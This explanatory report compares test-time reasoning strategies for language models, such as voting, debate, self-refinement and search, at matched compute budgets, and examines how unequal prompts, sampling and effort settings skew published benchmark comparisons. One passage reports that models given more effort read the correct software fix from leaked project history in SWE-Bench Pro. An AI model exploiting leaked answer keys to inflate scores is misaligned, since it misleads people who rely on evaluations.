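| Debate | Several copies answer, read each other's answers and revise their own, often ending in a vote |
| Mixture-of-agents | Several copies answer, then one or more further layers of calls merge the answers |
| Tree of Thoughts | Proposes several next steps, rates them and continues from the best |

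### What counts as the same budget?

Suppose five copies of a model debate a 100-token question for three rounds, and every answer is 300 tokens long. In the second and third rounds, each copy rereads the question and reads the other four copies' answers from the previous round. The table shows how many independent samples you could buy for the cost of the debate, again at GPT-6 Astra's prices.

| Unit of the budget | Debate | One sample | Samples at equal cost |
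|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 15 | 1 | 15 |
| Tokens written | 4,500 | 300 | 15 |
| Price | $0.36 | $0.016 | 22 |
| Tokens read and written | 18,000 | 400 | 45 |
| Waiting time | Three answers in a row | One answer | Any number, with enough chips |

Suppose the debate reaches 72% accuracy, while voting reaches 71% with 15 samples, 73% with 22 and 74% with 45. The debate wins if the budget is measured in calls or written tokens, but voting wins if it is measured in money, total tokens or waiting time.

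Energy use depends on the hardware and on how many requests share it. Reading a token usually takes less energy than writing one, because the chips process many input tokens each time they load the model's weights. An energy budget would therefore probably allow 15 to 45 samples here.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, gives a formula for the total-token row. If K copies debate for T rounds, and a fraction r of a single sample's tokens are written rather than read, the debate costs as much as

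k = KT + (T − 1)K(K − 1)r

samples. Here that is 15 + 40 × 0.75 = 45. In an actual debate of this size, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi measured a cost of about 22 samples.

The budgets don't always have to match exactly. A researcher has to give voting at least as much computation as debate to show that debate is better, but a vote that does equally well with less computation is enough to show that it isn't. The simplest such test is a vote over the answers the debaters gave before reading each other's.

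### The 2024 comparison

*Reasoning in Token Economies* (Wang, Jain and colleagues, 2024) compared seven strategies at equal budgets: chain of thought with voting, debate, Reflexion, Plan-and-Solve, least-to-most, Tree of Thoughts and progressive-hint prompting, which feeds the model's earlier answers back to it as hints. It tested them on GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Mistral 7B, Mixtral 8x7B and Llama 2 70B.

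Each question had a maximum budget of 20 queries or 10,000 tokens, counting input and output. That allowed 20 samples for voting, three rounds of debate among six copies of the model (18 queries), or ten attempts with nine reflections for Reflexion (19 queries).

Voting generally beat debate and Reflexion on three math benchmarks and one commonsense benchmark. On HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from several documents, voting was only competitive, and Plan-and-Solve with voting did better than plain chain of thought with voting.

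Debate and voting are the same method for the first six queries, since six copies of the model answer independently. Once the copies began reading each other's answers, accuracy rose more slowly than it did with further independent samples. The answers also became less varied with each round, so later rounds added fewer new candidate answers.

Reflexion has a different weakness, since it relies on the model to recognize its own mistakes. In a preprint of the study, Wang and colleagues reported that GPT-4 accepted 99.2% of its correct answers on GSM8K but rejected only 15.6% of its wrong ones. On HotpotQA it rejected only 2.9% of its wrong answers. When the researchers gave Reflexion feedback on whether each answer was correct, it beat voting by a wide margin.

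The evidence for voting is less certain than the summary suggests. Wang and colleagues used 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals or significance tests, so chance could explain many of the smaller differences.

### The 2026 replication

Mirzaei repeated the comparison in July 2026 with smaller models and proper error estimates. The study used the 1.5-, 3- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, with 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. Every method answered the same questions, and none received the correct answers as feedback.

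Mirzaei measured how many tokens each method wrote, including critiques, reflections and debate messages, rather than setting one cap for all methods. The study then compared each method's accuracy with that of voting at the same token count. To save computation, Mirzaei sampled 16 chains per question once, then repeatedly drew subsets of them to estimate the accuracy and token use of voting with 1 to 16 samples. The study used linear interpolation to estimate voting's accuracy at token counts between those points.

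The table shows each method's accuracy minus that of voting with the same budget, in percentage points. Asterisks mark differences that remained significant after correcting for the number of methods tested in that column.

| Method | 1.5B, GSM8K | 1.5B, MATH | 3B, GSM8K | 3B, MATH | 7B, GSM8K | 7B, MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One greedy chain | +1.9 | +3.2 | −1.1 | +5.7 | −1.5 | −1.2 |
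| Plan-and-Solve | −0.1 | −0.2 | −1.7 | +4.9 | – | – |
| Self-Refine, 3 rounds | −6.3 | −6.3 | −4.7* | −5.1 | −3.6* | −6.3* |
| Reflexion | +3.9 | +1.7 | −1.4 | −1.5 | – | – |
| Reflexion, forced to retry | −5.0 | −9.0* | −5.3* | −4.2 | −5.5* | −10.1* |
| Best-of-8 | −7.7* | −8.1* | −4.9 | −14.1* | −2.6 | −2.4 |
| Debate, 3 copies | −5.2 | −5.6 | −2.3 | −2.4 | – | – |

No method did significantly better than voting in any of the 36 comparisons, and in ten the method did significantly worse. Only two of those ten differences remained significant after a stricter correction for all 36 comparisons. Still, Self-Refine, forced Reflexion and Best-of-8 did worse than voting in all 18 of their comparisons, which would be very unlikely if they were as good as voting.

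Self-Refine's three rounds of criticism used about five or six times as many tokens as one greedy chain, but its accuracy was identical in five of the six settings and lower in the sixth. Voting with the same number of tokens produced more correct answers.

The first row mainly compares greedy decoding with sampling, so its gains don't show that one chain beats a vote. Because a single chain uses about as much computation as one sample, it was compared with one random sample rather than several.

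Reflexion's good results on the smallest model have a similar explanation. The 1.5B model judged its first answer correct on every question, so it never reflected or retried, and the method amounted to a single chain of thought. When Mirzaei forced it to make three further attempts, accuracy fell below that of voting. Reflexion can behave very differently on another model. The 3B model stopped after its first answer on 77% of GSM8K questions and 31% of MATH questions.

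### Should the model pick the answer, or should a vote?

Best-of-8 allows a stricter test because the model's own choice and a vote can both use the same eight samples. Mirzaei had the model pick the best answer, then counted the votes among the same eight.

| Model and benchmark | Model picks | Vote | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% | −8.0 points |
| 1.5B, MATH | 46.7% | 58.0% | −11.3 points |
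| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% | −5.3 points |
| 3B, MATH | 52.0% | 69.3% | −17.3 points |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% | −2.0 points |
| 7B, MATH | 71.3% | 72.7% | −1.3 points |

The differences are significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest. The gap shrank mainly because the larger model agreed with the vote more often. On GSM8K, the number of disagreements fell from 30 at 1.5B to 8 at 7B. When they disagreed and exactly one was right, it was usually the vote, even at 7B, where the model was right in 20% of those cases on GSM8K and 33% on MATH. There are too few of these cases to predict what a much larger model would do.

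The limit of 1,024 tokens per call cut off some MATH solutions before they reached an answer. This hurts a method with one final response more than a vote that needs only some of its samples to finish. Mirzaei therefore repeated the analysis on questions that every method had finished. At 7B, this left 109 of the 150 questions, and Best-of-8 went from 2.4 points below voting at equal budget to 2.7 points above it, a significant gain (p = 0.024). Self-Refine was still 4.5 points below voting, but the difference was no longer significant. The finished questions are probably easier than the rest, so neither analysis shows which method is better at 7B.

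The replication strengthens the 2024 result by adding confidence intervals, more questions per dataset and models below 7B, and by matching the compute each method actually uses. But it covers only mathematics and models from one family, and Mirzaei didn't run debate, Plan-and-Solve or ordinary Reflexion at 7B.

Mirzaei also counted only the tokens the model wrote, while the 2024 study counted input tokens too. Leaving out input tokens favors the elaborate methods, which feed earlier answers back to the model. When Mirzaei included input tokens for Best-of-8, that method's deficit on MATH with the 3B model grew from 14.1 to 16.8 points.

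### How rankings reverse as samples grow

Even in a fair comparison, one technique can also win at a small budget and another at a large one. *Rethinking the Role of Prompting Strategies in LLM Test-Time Scaling* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares eight prompting strategies, both with equal numbers of samples and at equal prices. It tests them with six models, including Llama 3 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini, on six benchmarks in mathematics and science.

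More complicated prompts sometimes won at small budgets, but at large budgets plain chain of thought had the best average accuracy on every model. About 80% of the results for individual models and benchmarks followed the same trend.

One of their examples is a GSM8K question with three possible answers. With step-back prompting, the model gives the right answer with probability 0.64 and the two wrong ones with probabilities 0.35 and 0.01. With plain chain of thought, the probabilities are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Step-back prompting is better for a single sample, but its mistakes are concentrated on one answer, so that answer is more likely to win a vote across several samples than either wrong answer is with chain of thought.

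With three samples, a vote is right if at least two samples are right. If all three differ, a random tie-break picks the right one a third of the time. For chain of thought, this gives

3 × 0.60² × 0.40 + 0.60³ + (6 × 0.60 × 0.20 × 0.20) / 3 = 0.696

The table continues the comparison. Its row for 20 samples is a new calculation based on the same probabilities.

| Samples in the vote | Step-back prompting | Chain of thought |
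|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0% | 60.0% |
| 3 | 70.9% | 69.6% |
| 5 | 75.7% | 76.9% |
| 20 | about 91% | about 97% |
| Very many | 100% | 100% |

Chain of thought overtakes step-back prompting between three and five samples. The right answer's lead over the most likely wrong answer matters more in a larger vote, and that lead is 0.40 for chain of thought and 0.29 for step-back prompting. With enough samples, both strategies always get this question right, because the right answer is the most likely one under both.

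A reversal can also be permanent, because a vote over very many samples returns the most likely answer even if it is wrong. In another example from the paper, least-to-most prompting gives the right answer with probability 0.4 and a particular wrong answer with probability 0.5. Chain of thought gives the right answer with probability 0.3, but no wrong answer has a probability above 0.2. With one sample, least-to-most is more accurate. As the number of samples grows, its accuracy on this question falls toward 0%, while that of chain of thought rises toward 100%.

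When a model votes over a very large number of sampled answers, its accuracy on a whole benchmark is therefore the share of questions on which the right answer is the most likely one, plus a fraction of any ties. Liu and colleagues estimated this limit for each model, averaged over the benchmarks. For Qwen2.5 7B, it was 88.2% with chain of thought, 87.6% with least-to-most, 87.2% with step-back prompting and 86.4% with no instruction. For GPT-4o mini, chain of thought led no instruction by only 0.1 points, 90.0% to 89.9%.

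Chain of thought ("Let's think step by step") won everywhere, but by small margins. The condition without an instruction didn't restrict the output, so the models could reason there too. In practice, a complicated prompt is rarely worth the extra computation when the budget allows many samples.

The best technique can also change more than once as the budget grows, which a comparison at a single budget would not show. For Llama 3 8B on GSM8K, least-to-most prompting was best with one sample, chain of thought with 3 to 10, and step-back prompting with 20 to 1,000.

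### Can several copies of a model beat a vote?

The clearest result in favor of having copies of a model exchange answers comes from *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency*, a student workshop paper by Wunderlich, Kaesberg and colleagues (2026). They tested Llama 3.1 70B on 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, using up to about 20 times the computation of one chain of thought.

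| Method | Best accuracy | Setting that reached it |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 64.3% | – |
| Voting | 68.7% | 10 samples |
| Debate | 70.0% | 4 copies, 2 rounds |
| Mixture-of-agents | 71.4% | 5 copies, 4 layers |

Self-Refine scored below a single chain of thought despite using more computation. For budgets up to three times the computation of one chain, the researchers recommend voting, because mixture-of-agents needs more calls than that allows.

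Each accuracy has a margin of error of about 3 points, so mixture-of-agents' 2.7-point lead over voting is uncertain. The researchers also chose the best of many settings, which gave debate and mixture-of-agents more chances of a lucky high score because they each have two numbers to vary and voting has only one. But mixture-of-agents also did well in further tests with an 8-billion-parameter model and another benchmark, so luck is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

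Sajjadi Mohammadabadi got a different result in November 2026 with Llama 3.1 8B on 250 MMLU-Pro questions. With equal numbers of tokens, debate scored 1.5 points below voting (95% interval −6.5 to +3.5), and mixture-of-agents scored 7.2 points below voting (−11.8 to −2.8). Debate also made errors harder to notice, because all five copies of the model agreed on a wrong answer for 16.4% of the questions, compared with 2.4% for five independent samples.

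This disagreement may come partly from how the two experiments measured the budget. Wunderlich and colleagues estimated the time that the chips would need for arithmetic and for moving the model's weights. On that measure, reading other copies' answers uses little of the budget. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi counted input and output tokens equally, so reading uses a lot of it. The experiments also used different prompts and settings, so measuring the effect of the unit alone would require applying both units to the same outputs.

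Other results from 2026 mostly favor voting or show little difference. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) compared debates among three agents over three rounds with votes over nine samples, using a pool of 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer but had no advantage over the vote, and nearly all of its benefit came from the first exchange. *Statistical Scouting Finds Debate-Safe but Not Debate-Useful Cases* (2026) reports that debate beat voting slightly on average, with many gains and losses canceling out. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), ten copies of the same 7- or 8-billion-parameter model did not benefit from debating. Having each copy correct its own work alone gave a better trade-off between computation and accuracy.

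Sajjadi Mohammadabadi also re-examined the published tables of nine studies. In 123 comparisons, a multi-agent system beat a single greedy answer, but in 53 of these the advantage disappeared against repeated sampling. Against sampling or a matched budget, multi-agent systems scored 4.2 points lower on average. That average doesn't represent the whole field, because six of the nine studies were skeptical audits.

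### When revising an answer can help

Whether revision helps depends on how often it fixes wrong answers and how often it spoils right ones. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi expresses this as

change in accuracy = (1 − p)f − ps

where p is the accuracy before revision, f is the chance of fixing a wrong answer and s is the chance of spoiling a right one. Revision helps only if p is below f / (f + s). Suppose f is 20% and s is 5%, which puts the threshold at 80%. A model at 60% accuracy would gain 8 points and lose 3, for a net gain of 5. A model at 90% would gain 2 points and lose 4.5.

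Revision can help even an accurate model when feedback is reliable. If a program can test a solution, the system can reject revisions that break it, so s is close to zero. Consistent with this, Reflexion beat voting when Wang and colleagues gave it feedback on which answers were correct. A model trained to check answers can also help. Mirzaei cites work by Zhang and colleagues in which one with 7 billion parameters chose answers better than a majority vote did.

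For a comparison to be fair, the simpler method must get the same feedback as the more complex one. If a program can check answers, repeated sampling can return the first answer that passes instead of taking a vote.

### Search with a stronger model

Wang and colleagues found one case where search clearly beat voting on the same budget. In the Game of 24, a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. Tree of Thoughts, the search method, won by a large margin with GPT-4, while voting stopped improving early, but voting won with the weaker GPT-3.5.

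The search depended on good judgments of which partial solutions to continue. Accuracy dropped steeply when the researchers replaced the model's ratings with random ones. But the model rating the steps could be weaker than the one proposing them. The search solved 76% of 100 puzzles for $159.87 when GPT-4 did both, and 72% for $33.53 when GPT-3.5 rated GPT-4's steps.

This is good evidence that search can beat voting, but the game suits search unusually well because a player can often see that the remaining numbers can't make 24. A program can also check a finished solution instantly, so sampling solutions until one passes would have been a stronger baseline than voting.

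### Refining one answer or sampling several

The strongest claim for refinement comes from *The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025), which tested five open-weight models with at least 20 billion parameters on two years of AIME competition problems and on GPQA Diamond. Each model wrote three, six or nine solutions, either independently or in a sequence where each attempt could build on the earlier ones. Both conditions combined the answers by voting, with various weights.

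Sequential attempts beat independent ones in 43 of 45 comparisons. The largest gap was for Qwen3-235B on AIME 2025, where it solved 76.7% of the problems with six sequential attempts and 30.0% with six independent ones.

The budgets were less equal than they seem, because Sharma and Chopra allowed up to 4,096 tokens per attempt but did not match the number of tokens the models actually used. When attempts are sequential, the model also has to read the earlier ones, and the limit counts only the tokens it writes.

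The limit may have hurt the independent attempts. AIME solutions can be long, and in Althoubi's tests Qwen3-8B averaged about 5,000 tokens on such problems even with its reasoning mode off. An independent attempt that reaches the limit ends without an answer, while a sequential one can continue from where the last one stopped. The results fit this explanation, since sequential attempts led by an average of about 19 points on AIME but only 4.5 on GPQA Diamond.

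Some of the paper's figures also conflict. One table gives GPT-OSS-120B 66.7% accuracy on AIME 2024 with six sequential attempts, while another gives at most 56.7% for the same setting under any of seven voting rules. At the lower figure, sequential attempts would only tie with independent ones. Refinement may well work better for stronger models than for the small ones in Mirzaei's study, but showing this would require a test that measures the tokens used and lets every solution finish.

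### One long chain as the rival

Besides voting, another simple way to spend a larger budget is to have a reasoning model write one longer chain. In *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, Tran and Kiela (2026) compared a single chain with five multi-agent designs, allowing each system the same total number of thinking tokens. They tested four models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on two sets of questions that require combining several facts. The table shows average accuracy for the single chain, debate and a sequential design in which a planner divides the question into steps.

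| Thinking tokens allowed | One chain | Sequential steps | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 29.0% | 36.4% | 37.0% |
| 1,000 | 41.8% | 37.9% | 38.8% |
| 10,000 | 42.6% | 38.7% | 42.0% |

The single chain did best at 1,000 tokens and stayed slightly ahead at 10,000. At 100 tokens, the models could hardly reason before answering. The multi-agent designs may have had an advantage at that budget because it did not count the messages agents wrote to each other outside their thinking.

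With Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate still scored higher than a single chain on one of the two benchmarks, for example 47.0% to 41.9% with 5,000 tokens. The model often used much less than its full thinking budget, and splitting the work into several calls produced more visible reasoning. When Tran and Kiela prompted the model to analyze the question at greater length in a single chain, accuracy rose to 45.5%, so much of debate's lead probably came from extra thinking.

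Dividing the work did help when the input was badly damaged. When the researchers replaced 70% of the context's tokens with random ones, Qwen3-30B did better with sequential steps than with a single chain. When they replaced 30%, it still did better with a single chain. Splitting a task may therefore help when a model struggles to separate relevant information from misleading text.

### When there is nothing to count

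Voting doesn't work for essays, summaries or designs, because no two outputs are the same. Self-Refine's inventors intended it largely for such open-ended tasks, where there is more to criticize than in a math problem with one right answer. Mirzaei suggests that refinement may well beat picking one draft at random, but did not test this.

A stronger baseline would be to have the model write several drafts independently and then choose or merge them in one further call. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi recommends this comparison, with equal token budgets, for any multi-round system that produces free-form text. It would show whether later rounds of criticism or discussion improve the result more than additional drafts do.

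## How do unequal test conditions distort comparisons between models?

Published scores for different models often come from different prompts, numbers of samples and amounts of reasoning. The gap between two such scores therefore combines the effects of the models and the techniques. Testing both models under both sets of conditions can separate these effects.

### Gemini Ultra against GPT-4

*Gemini* (2023), Google's technical report on its first Gemini models, gave the largest one, Gemini Ultra, a score of 90.04% on the MMLU exam, just above the 89.8% estimated for human experts. Google compared this with a previous best of 86.4% from GPT-4, but GPT-4 had answered from a prompt with five demonstrations, while Gemini Ultra had written 32 chains of thought for every question.

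Google's main results table also contained the other two scores.

| | Five demonstrations | 32 chains of thought | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini Ultra | 83.7% | 90.04% | 6.34 points |
| GPT-4 | 86.4% | 87.29% | 0.89 points |
| Gemini Ultra's lead | −2.70 points | +2.75 points | +5.45 points |

GPT-4 scored higher with five demonstrations, and Gemini Ultra scored higher with 32 chains of thought. The gap between them shifted by 5.45 points, an interaction far larger than chance would explain on an exam with about 14,000 questions. No change of scale would remove the interaction, because a different model leads in each condition.

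Gemini Ultra's advertised lead over GPT-4 was 3.64 points, but its score of 90.04% used 32 chains of thought, while GPT-4's 86.4% used five demonstrations. When both models use five demonstrations, Gemini Ultra trails by 2.70 points, and switching it to 32 chains raises its score by 6.34 points. When both use 32 chains, Gemini Ultra leads by 2.75 points. The other 0.89 points of the advertised lead come from not using that method with GPT-4.

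### What the routing rule contributed

Google obtained Gemini Ultra's 90.04% with a rule called uncertainty-routed chain of thought, which accepts the most common answer only if enough of the chains agree on it. Otherwise, it ignores the chains and uses the model's greedy direct answer. With a 60% threshold, for example, the rule returns option B if 24 of 32 chains choose it. If only 14 do, it returns the direct answer, which might be C. Google set the threshold for each model on separate validation questions.

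An appendix to *Gemini* compares the rule with simpler methods.

| Method | Gemini Ultra | GPT-4 | Gemini Ultra's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy direct answer | 84.0% | 84.2% | −0.2 points |
| Plain vote over 32 chains | 85.0% | about 87.3% | about −2.3 points |
| Vote with the routing rule | 90.0% | 87.3% | +2.7 points |

With a plain vote, GPT-4 would have kept its lead. The routing rule accounted for five of the six points Gemini Ultra gained and did not improve GPT-4's score.

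The rule could combine two methods with 84% and 85% accuracy into one with 90% because they failed on different questions. Compared with direct answers, voting gained 6 points on questions where Gemini Ultra's chains agreed and lost 5 on questions where they disagreed, with both figures measured as a share of the whole exam. A plain vote therefore gains 1 point overall, while the rule gains 6 by using the vote only where the chains agree.

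Google applied the rule to both models, so the last row compares them under equal conditions. But a rule can suit one model better than another, and a different method might have helped GPT-4 more. Medprompt, for example, raised GPT-4's accuracy on medical exam questions by 8.5 points.

The size of the interaction also depends on whose GPT-4 baseline is used. OpenAI reported 86.4% for GPT-4, but Google measured 84.2% for GPT-4's greedy answers. With Google's figure, the interaction falls from 5.45 points to 2.9. The two companies may have used different prompts or versions of GPT-4.

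A similar mismatch affected comparisons on MMMU, a set of college-level questions about images. Google reported that Gemini Ultra beat the previous best score by more than 5 points and led in five of six disciplines. Gemini Ultra's score came from a vote over 32 answers (62.4%), while the score for GPT-4V, the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, came from a single answer (56.8%). With one answer each, Gemini Ultra led by 2.6 points overall and in four disciplines. Google gave no voted score for GPT-4V, so it is unknown whether voting would have helped both models equally.

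### The dispute over Grok 3

In February 2025, xAI released Grok 3. The announcement, *Grok 3 Beta* (2025), reported a score of 93.3% on AIME 2025, which had been held a week earlier. The score was labeled "cons@64", meaning that it came from a vote over 64 answers. An OpenAI employee objected that xAI's chart placed such scores next to a single-answer score for OpenAI's o3-mini at high effort. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* gives the figures.

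| Model | One answer | Vote over 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | 77.3% | 93.3% |
| Grok 3 mini | 82% | 90.8% |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6% | Not in xAI's chart |

With one answer per problem, o3-mini led both Grok models. Its voted score is missing, but the other rows allow a rough estimate. Voting removed about 70% of Grok 3's errors and 49% of Grok 3 mini's. If it had removed similar shares of o3-mini's errors, o3-mini would have scored 93% to 96%, matching or beating Grok 3. Grok 3's advertised lead was only two more correct answers on 30 problems.

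Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, rejected the criticism, saying "We just used the same method you guys used," according to LatestLY. OpenAI had published charts that mixed voted and single-answer scores, but Data Phoenix reports that it did so to show that one answer from o3-mini beat a vote by its older model, o1. The extra computation went to o1, so it could not explain o3-mini's lead. In xAI's chart, the winning model received the extra computation, which could have contributed to its lead.

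The objection doesn't apply to every result in the release. *Grok 3 Scales Up*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, notes that Grok 3 mini beat o3-mini at high effort on three other benchmarks without the additional computation. xAI had also published the single-answer scores that its critics used. But the charts had no explanation of their shaded regions, and Interconnects' *Grok 3 and an accelerating AI roadmap* pointed out that the inference cost was therefore unknown.

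### Effort settings, tools and parallel agents

By late 2026, readers could no longer tell from a model's name how much computation had produced its score. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 family, released in July, came in three sizes with five or six effort settings each, as Raschka describes. Another mode, Ultra, split the work among four subagents.

Tools and parallel agents can affect a benchmark score as much as a new model does. Humanity's Last Exam is a set of difficult questions from many academic fields. Scientific American's *New Grok 4 Takes on 'Humanity's Last Exam'*, from July 2025, reports that Grok 4 scored 25.4% alone, 38.6% with tools and 44.4% with several agents. A chart could therefore show a rival model that scored 35% as well ahead of Grok 4 alone or well behind Grok 4 with several agents.

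One way to handle varied test conditions is to report each rival's best available score. Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest* examines a launch table that xAI published in August 2026. The table labels the new Grok 4.6 "High" and gives rivals "the best of self-reported or publicly available results". Competitors had seven of the ten top scores. This method is generous to rivals, but their scores may come from different settings on different benchmarks.

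Epoch AI, a research group that tests models, lists results at different effort levels separately. Its *Grok-3 mini* page gives the model 140 on Epoch AI's combined index at high effort and 137 at low effort. Its *OTIS Mock AIME 2024-2025* page, which covers a mathematics test modeled on AIME, publishes the prompt, which asks for step-by-step solutions, and links to logs of the runs.

Artificial Analysis, another independent tester, compares non-reasoning models only with each other but compares reasoning models with both kinds, according to its *Grok 3 Reasoning Beta* page. This avoids some unfair comparisons.

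Two scores with the same model and benchmark names can still come from different tests. OpenAI announced that o3 had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, while Epoch AI later measured about 10%. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* notes that OpenAI had tested a prerelease version and that the problem set had since changed.

### Rankings at different effort levels

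*What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed study of effort settings. It tested eight models on competition mathematics, graduate-level science, command-line tasks and software repairs, changing only each model's effort level. The table shows the accuracy of five models on AIME 2026, averaged over ten attempts at each of 30 problems.

| Model | Reasoning off | Low effort | Highest effort tested |
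|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 79.7% | 72.3% | 97.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 65.0% | 96.3% | 95.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 55.3% | 96.7% | 99.7% |
| Inkling | 25.7% | 77.7% | 94.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 7.3% | 89.7% | 97.0% |

Claude Sonnet 5 ranked first with reasoning off, last at low effort and second at the highest effort tested. Going from no reasoning to low effort raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score by 41.4 points and lowered Claude Sonnet 5's by 7.4, a difference of nearly 49 points. The range of scores also shrank, from 72 points with reasoning off to 5 at the highest effort. The ranking at the highest effort is less certain because several confidence intervals overlap.

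Here too, "reasoning off" did not mean direct answering. This may explain some of the differences in the first column and help explain why Claude Sonnet 5 did no better at low effort than with reasoning off.

Two models set to "low" effort can use very different numbers of tokens, because developers create effort levels in different ways. Sun and colleagues list several. Kimi K3's training penalized work that exceeded a token budget for each problem, while Qwen3 enforces its budget by interrupting the model's reasoning. GLM-5.2 has no low setting.

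More effort can also help one model and hurt another. *CaveBench* (2026) tests whether models can work out physical mechanisms from images. On 200 questions, raising effort from low to high increased an OpenAI Sol model's accuracy from 59.5% to 74.0% but lowered a Gemini model's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The Sol model's lead grew from 44 to 66 percentage points.

In real-time tasks, time spent reasoning can be a disadvantage. *LOLPlay* (2026) had models play parts of the video game *League of Legends* in real time. GPT-6 Astra completed 9 of 36 tasks at low effort, 9 at medium and 6 at high, while its response time more than doubled from low to high. The other two models also did best at low effort. These differences of one to three tasks are only weak evidence that more reasoning hurts, but they give no support for using the highest setting by default.

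### Tasks that models solve at low effort and fail at high effort

Sun and colleagues found that models given extra effort often had higher total accuracy but lost some tasks they had solved with less. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol gained five tasks and lost eight when its effort was raised from "high" to "xhigh". All eight models lost at least one task on this benchmark between their lowest and highest settings.

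Such losses could arise by chance even if more effort didn't make those tasks harder, because each model attempted each command-line task only once per setting. A model with a 50% chance of solving a task at each effort level will solve it at the lower level and fail at the higher one 25% of the time. A split of five gains and eight losses is also consistent with chance (p = 0.58 on a McNemar test).

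The same pattern appeared with four attempts per setting on DeepSWE, a set of 113 long programming tasks. Going from high to xhigh effort, Claude Sonnet 5 gained 7 tasks and lost 12. A task counted as lost if the model had solved it at high effort but failed all four attempts at xhigh. Chance can produce such losses even with four attempts, because a task that a model solves one time in five at both levels has a 24% chance of counting as lost. The researchers report that losses occurred at about the rate expected by chance, and describe them as observed reversals rather than a systematic decline.

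One proposed method starts at the lowest effort and tries again at the highest only if an external check finds the answer wrong. On Terminal-Bench, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from 83.0% to 88.6% and cut its cost by 17.4%, compared with always using the highest effort tested. But the comparison gives this method two attempts and the other only one. A task counts as solved if either attempt succeeds, so the two-step method could never score below the single attempt.

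A comparison on DeepSWE allowed both methods a second attempt. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 76.8% of the tasks for $3.80 each by going from low to xhigh effort, and 79.9% for $6.04 each with two attempts at xhigh. Going from low to xhigh was cheaper but slightly less accurate, and it needs a reliable check, which many users don't have.

### When extra effort finds the answer key

A higher score at higher effort can also come from a flaw in the test. SWE-Bench Pro tests models on repairing real software, but its original files included a project history that could contain the correct repair. On a sample of 44 tasks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol read the correct repair in 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at xhigh. They then removed the history, restricted internet access and ran the tests again.

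| Model and test files | Low effort | Xhigh effort | Gain from effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, original | 61.4% | 77.3% | 15.9 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, corrected | 59.1% | 59.1% | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5, original | 54.5% | 79.5% | 25.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5, corrected | 56.8% | 50.0% | −6.8 points |

The apparent benefit of effort disappeared for both models. At xhigh effort, the leader also changed from Claude Sonnet 5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, although neither lead is statistically reliable with 44 tasks. The drop in scores is clearer, since all eight models did worse on the corrected files at their highest setting, five of them significantly.

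### The same score at a different cost

When a model solves nearly everything, its scores can hide large differences in cost. In *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026), Claude Opus 5 passed all five checks on a business-software task at each of five effort levels, but it cost $1.00 at low effort and $2.71 at high. The researchers rightly concluded that the unchanged score shows little about the value of effort, since the model had no room to improve. Earlier, identical failures at all five levels had led them to two faults in the grading software.

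Turning reasoning off doesn't always save money either. On tasks that GPT-5.6 Luna solved at every setting, Sun and colleagues found that it cost 4.6 times as much with reasoning off as at low effort, because it made an average of 21.5 model calls instead of 5.4 and had to process its growing history more often. Reporting only reasoning tokens would leave out this extra cost.

### Equal conditions or the best conditions for each model?

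Equal conditions make it easier to attribute a difference in scores to the models. If both models generate one answer per question, or both generate 64 and a vote selects the final answer, neither can score higher merely because its developer used more samples. Independent testers can also apply a fixed procedure to many models without tuning each one.

But equal conditions can also favor one model. On MMLU, Gemini Ultra led GPT-4 under one test condition and trailed it under another, so neither condition is a neutral basis for comparison. Testers can't always give models the same conditions, because some models can't run with reasoning off. A common token limit could cut off a model that writes long solutions, and a common prompt could lower the score of one that works better with another format.

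Testing each model under its best conditions avoids settings that nobody would choose. A customer who can set the effort level cares more about how well a model performs at a suitable setting than at a rival's setting. Developers also know how to get good results from their own models, so their scores can be a better guide to what is possible.

This approach favors models whose settings were searched more thoroughly, and a company has more reason to tune its own model than a competitor's. The highest of several scores also tends to overstate a model's accuracy because it is partly due to luck. If five settings were equally good and each score had an independent standard error of 2 points, the highest would exceed the true accuracy by about 2.3 points on average. Choosing the setting on one set of questions and reporting the score on another removes this bias.

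The test settings should depend on the claim. A comparison of what customers can get can use each model's best setting if all models are held to the same limit on price or waiting time. If the claim is that one model is more capable than another, its lead should also hold when both use the same techniques. Sun and colleagues cite Kapoor and colleagues, who recommend plotting accuracy against cost. Such a plot shows each model at several settings, so readers can compare models at their own budget.

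### What a report should state

To let readers separate a model's contribution from the contributions of reasoning, demonstrations and sampling, a report should give:

- the number of demonstrations, how the researchers chose them, and whether they contained worked reasoning
- whether reasoning was on or off, the exact effort setting, and how often supposedly direct answers contained written steps
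- the number of samples per question, the accuracy of a single sample, and the voting rule, including any threshold and the questions used to set it
- the tokens read and written per question, including hidden reasoning, tool use and other agents, with the total cost and waiting time
- the grader's method for finding and comparing answers, since some graders favor prompts with demonstrations, and its treatment of unfinished answers
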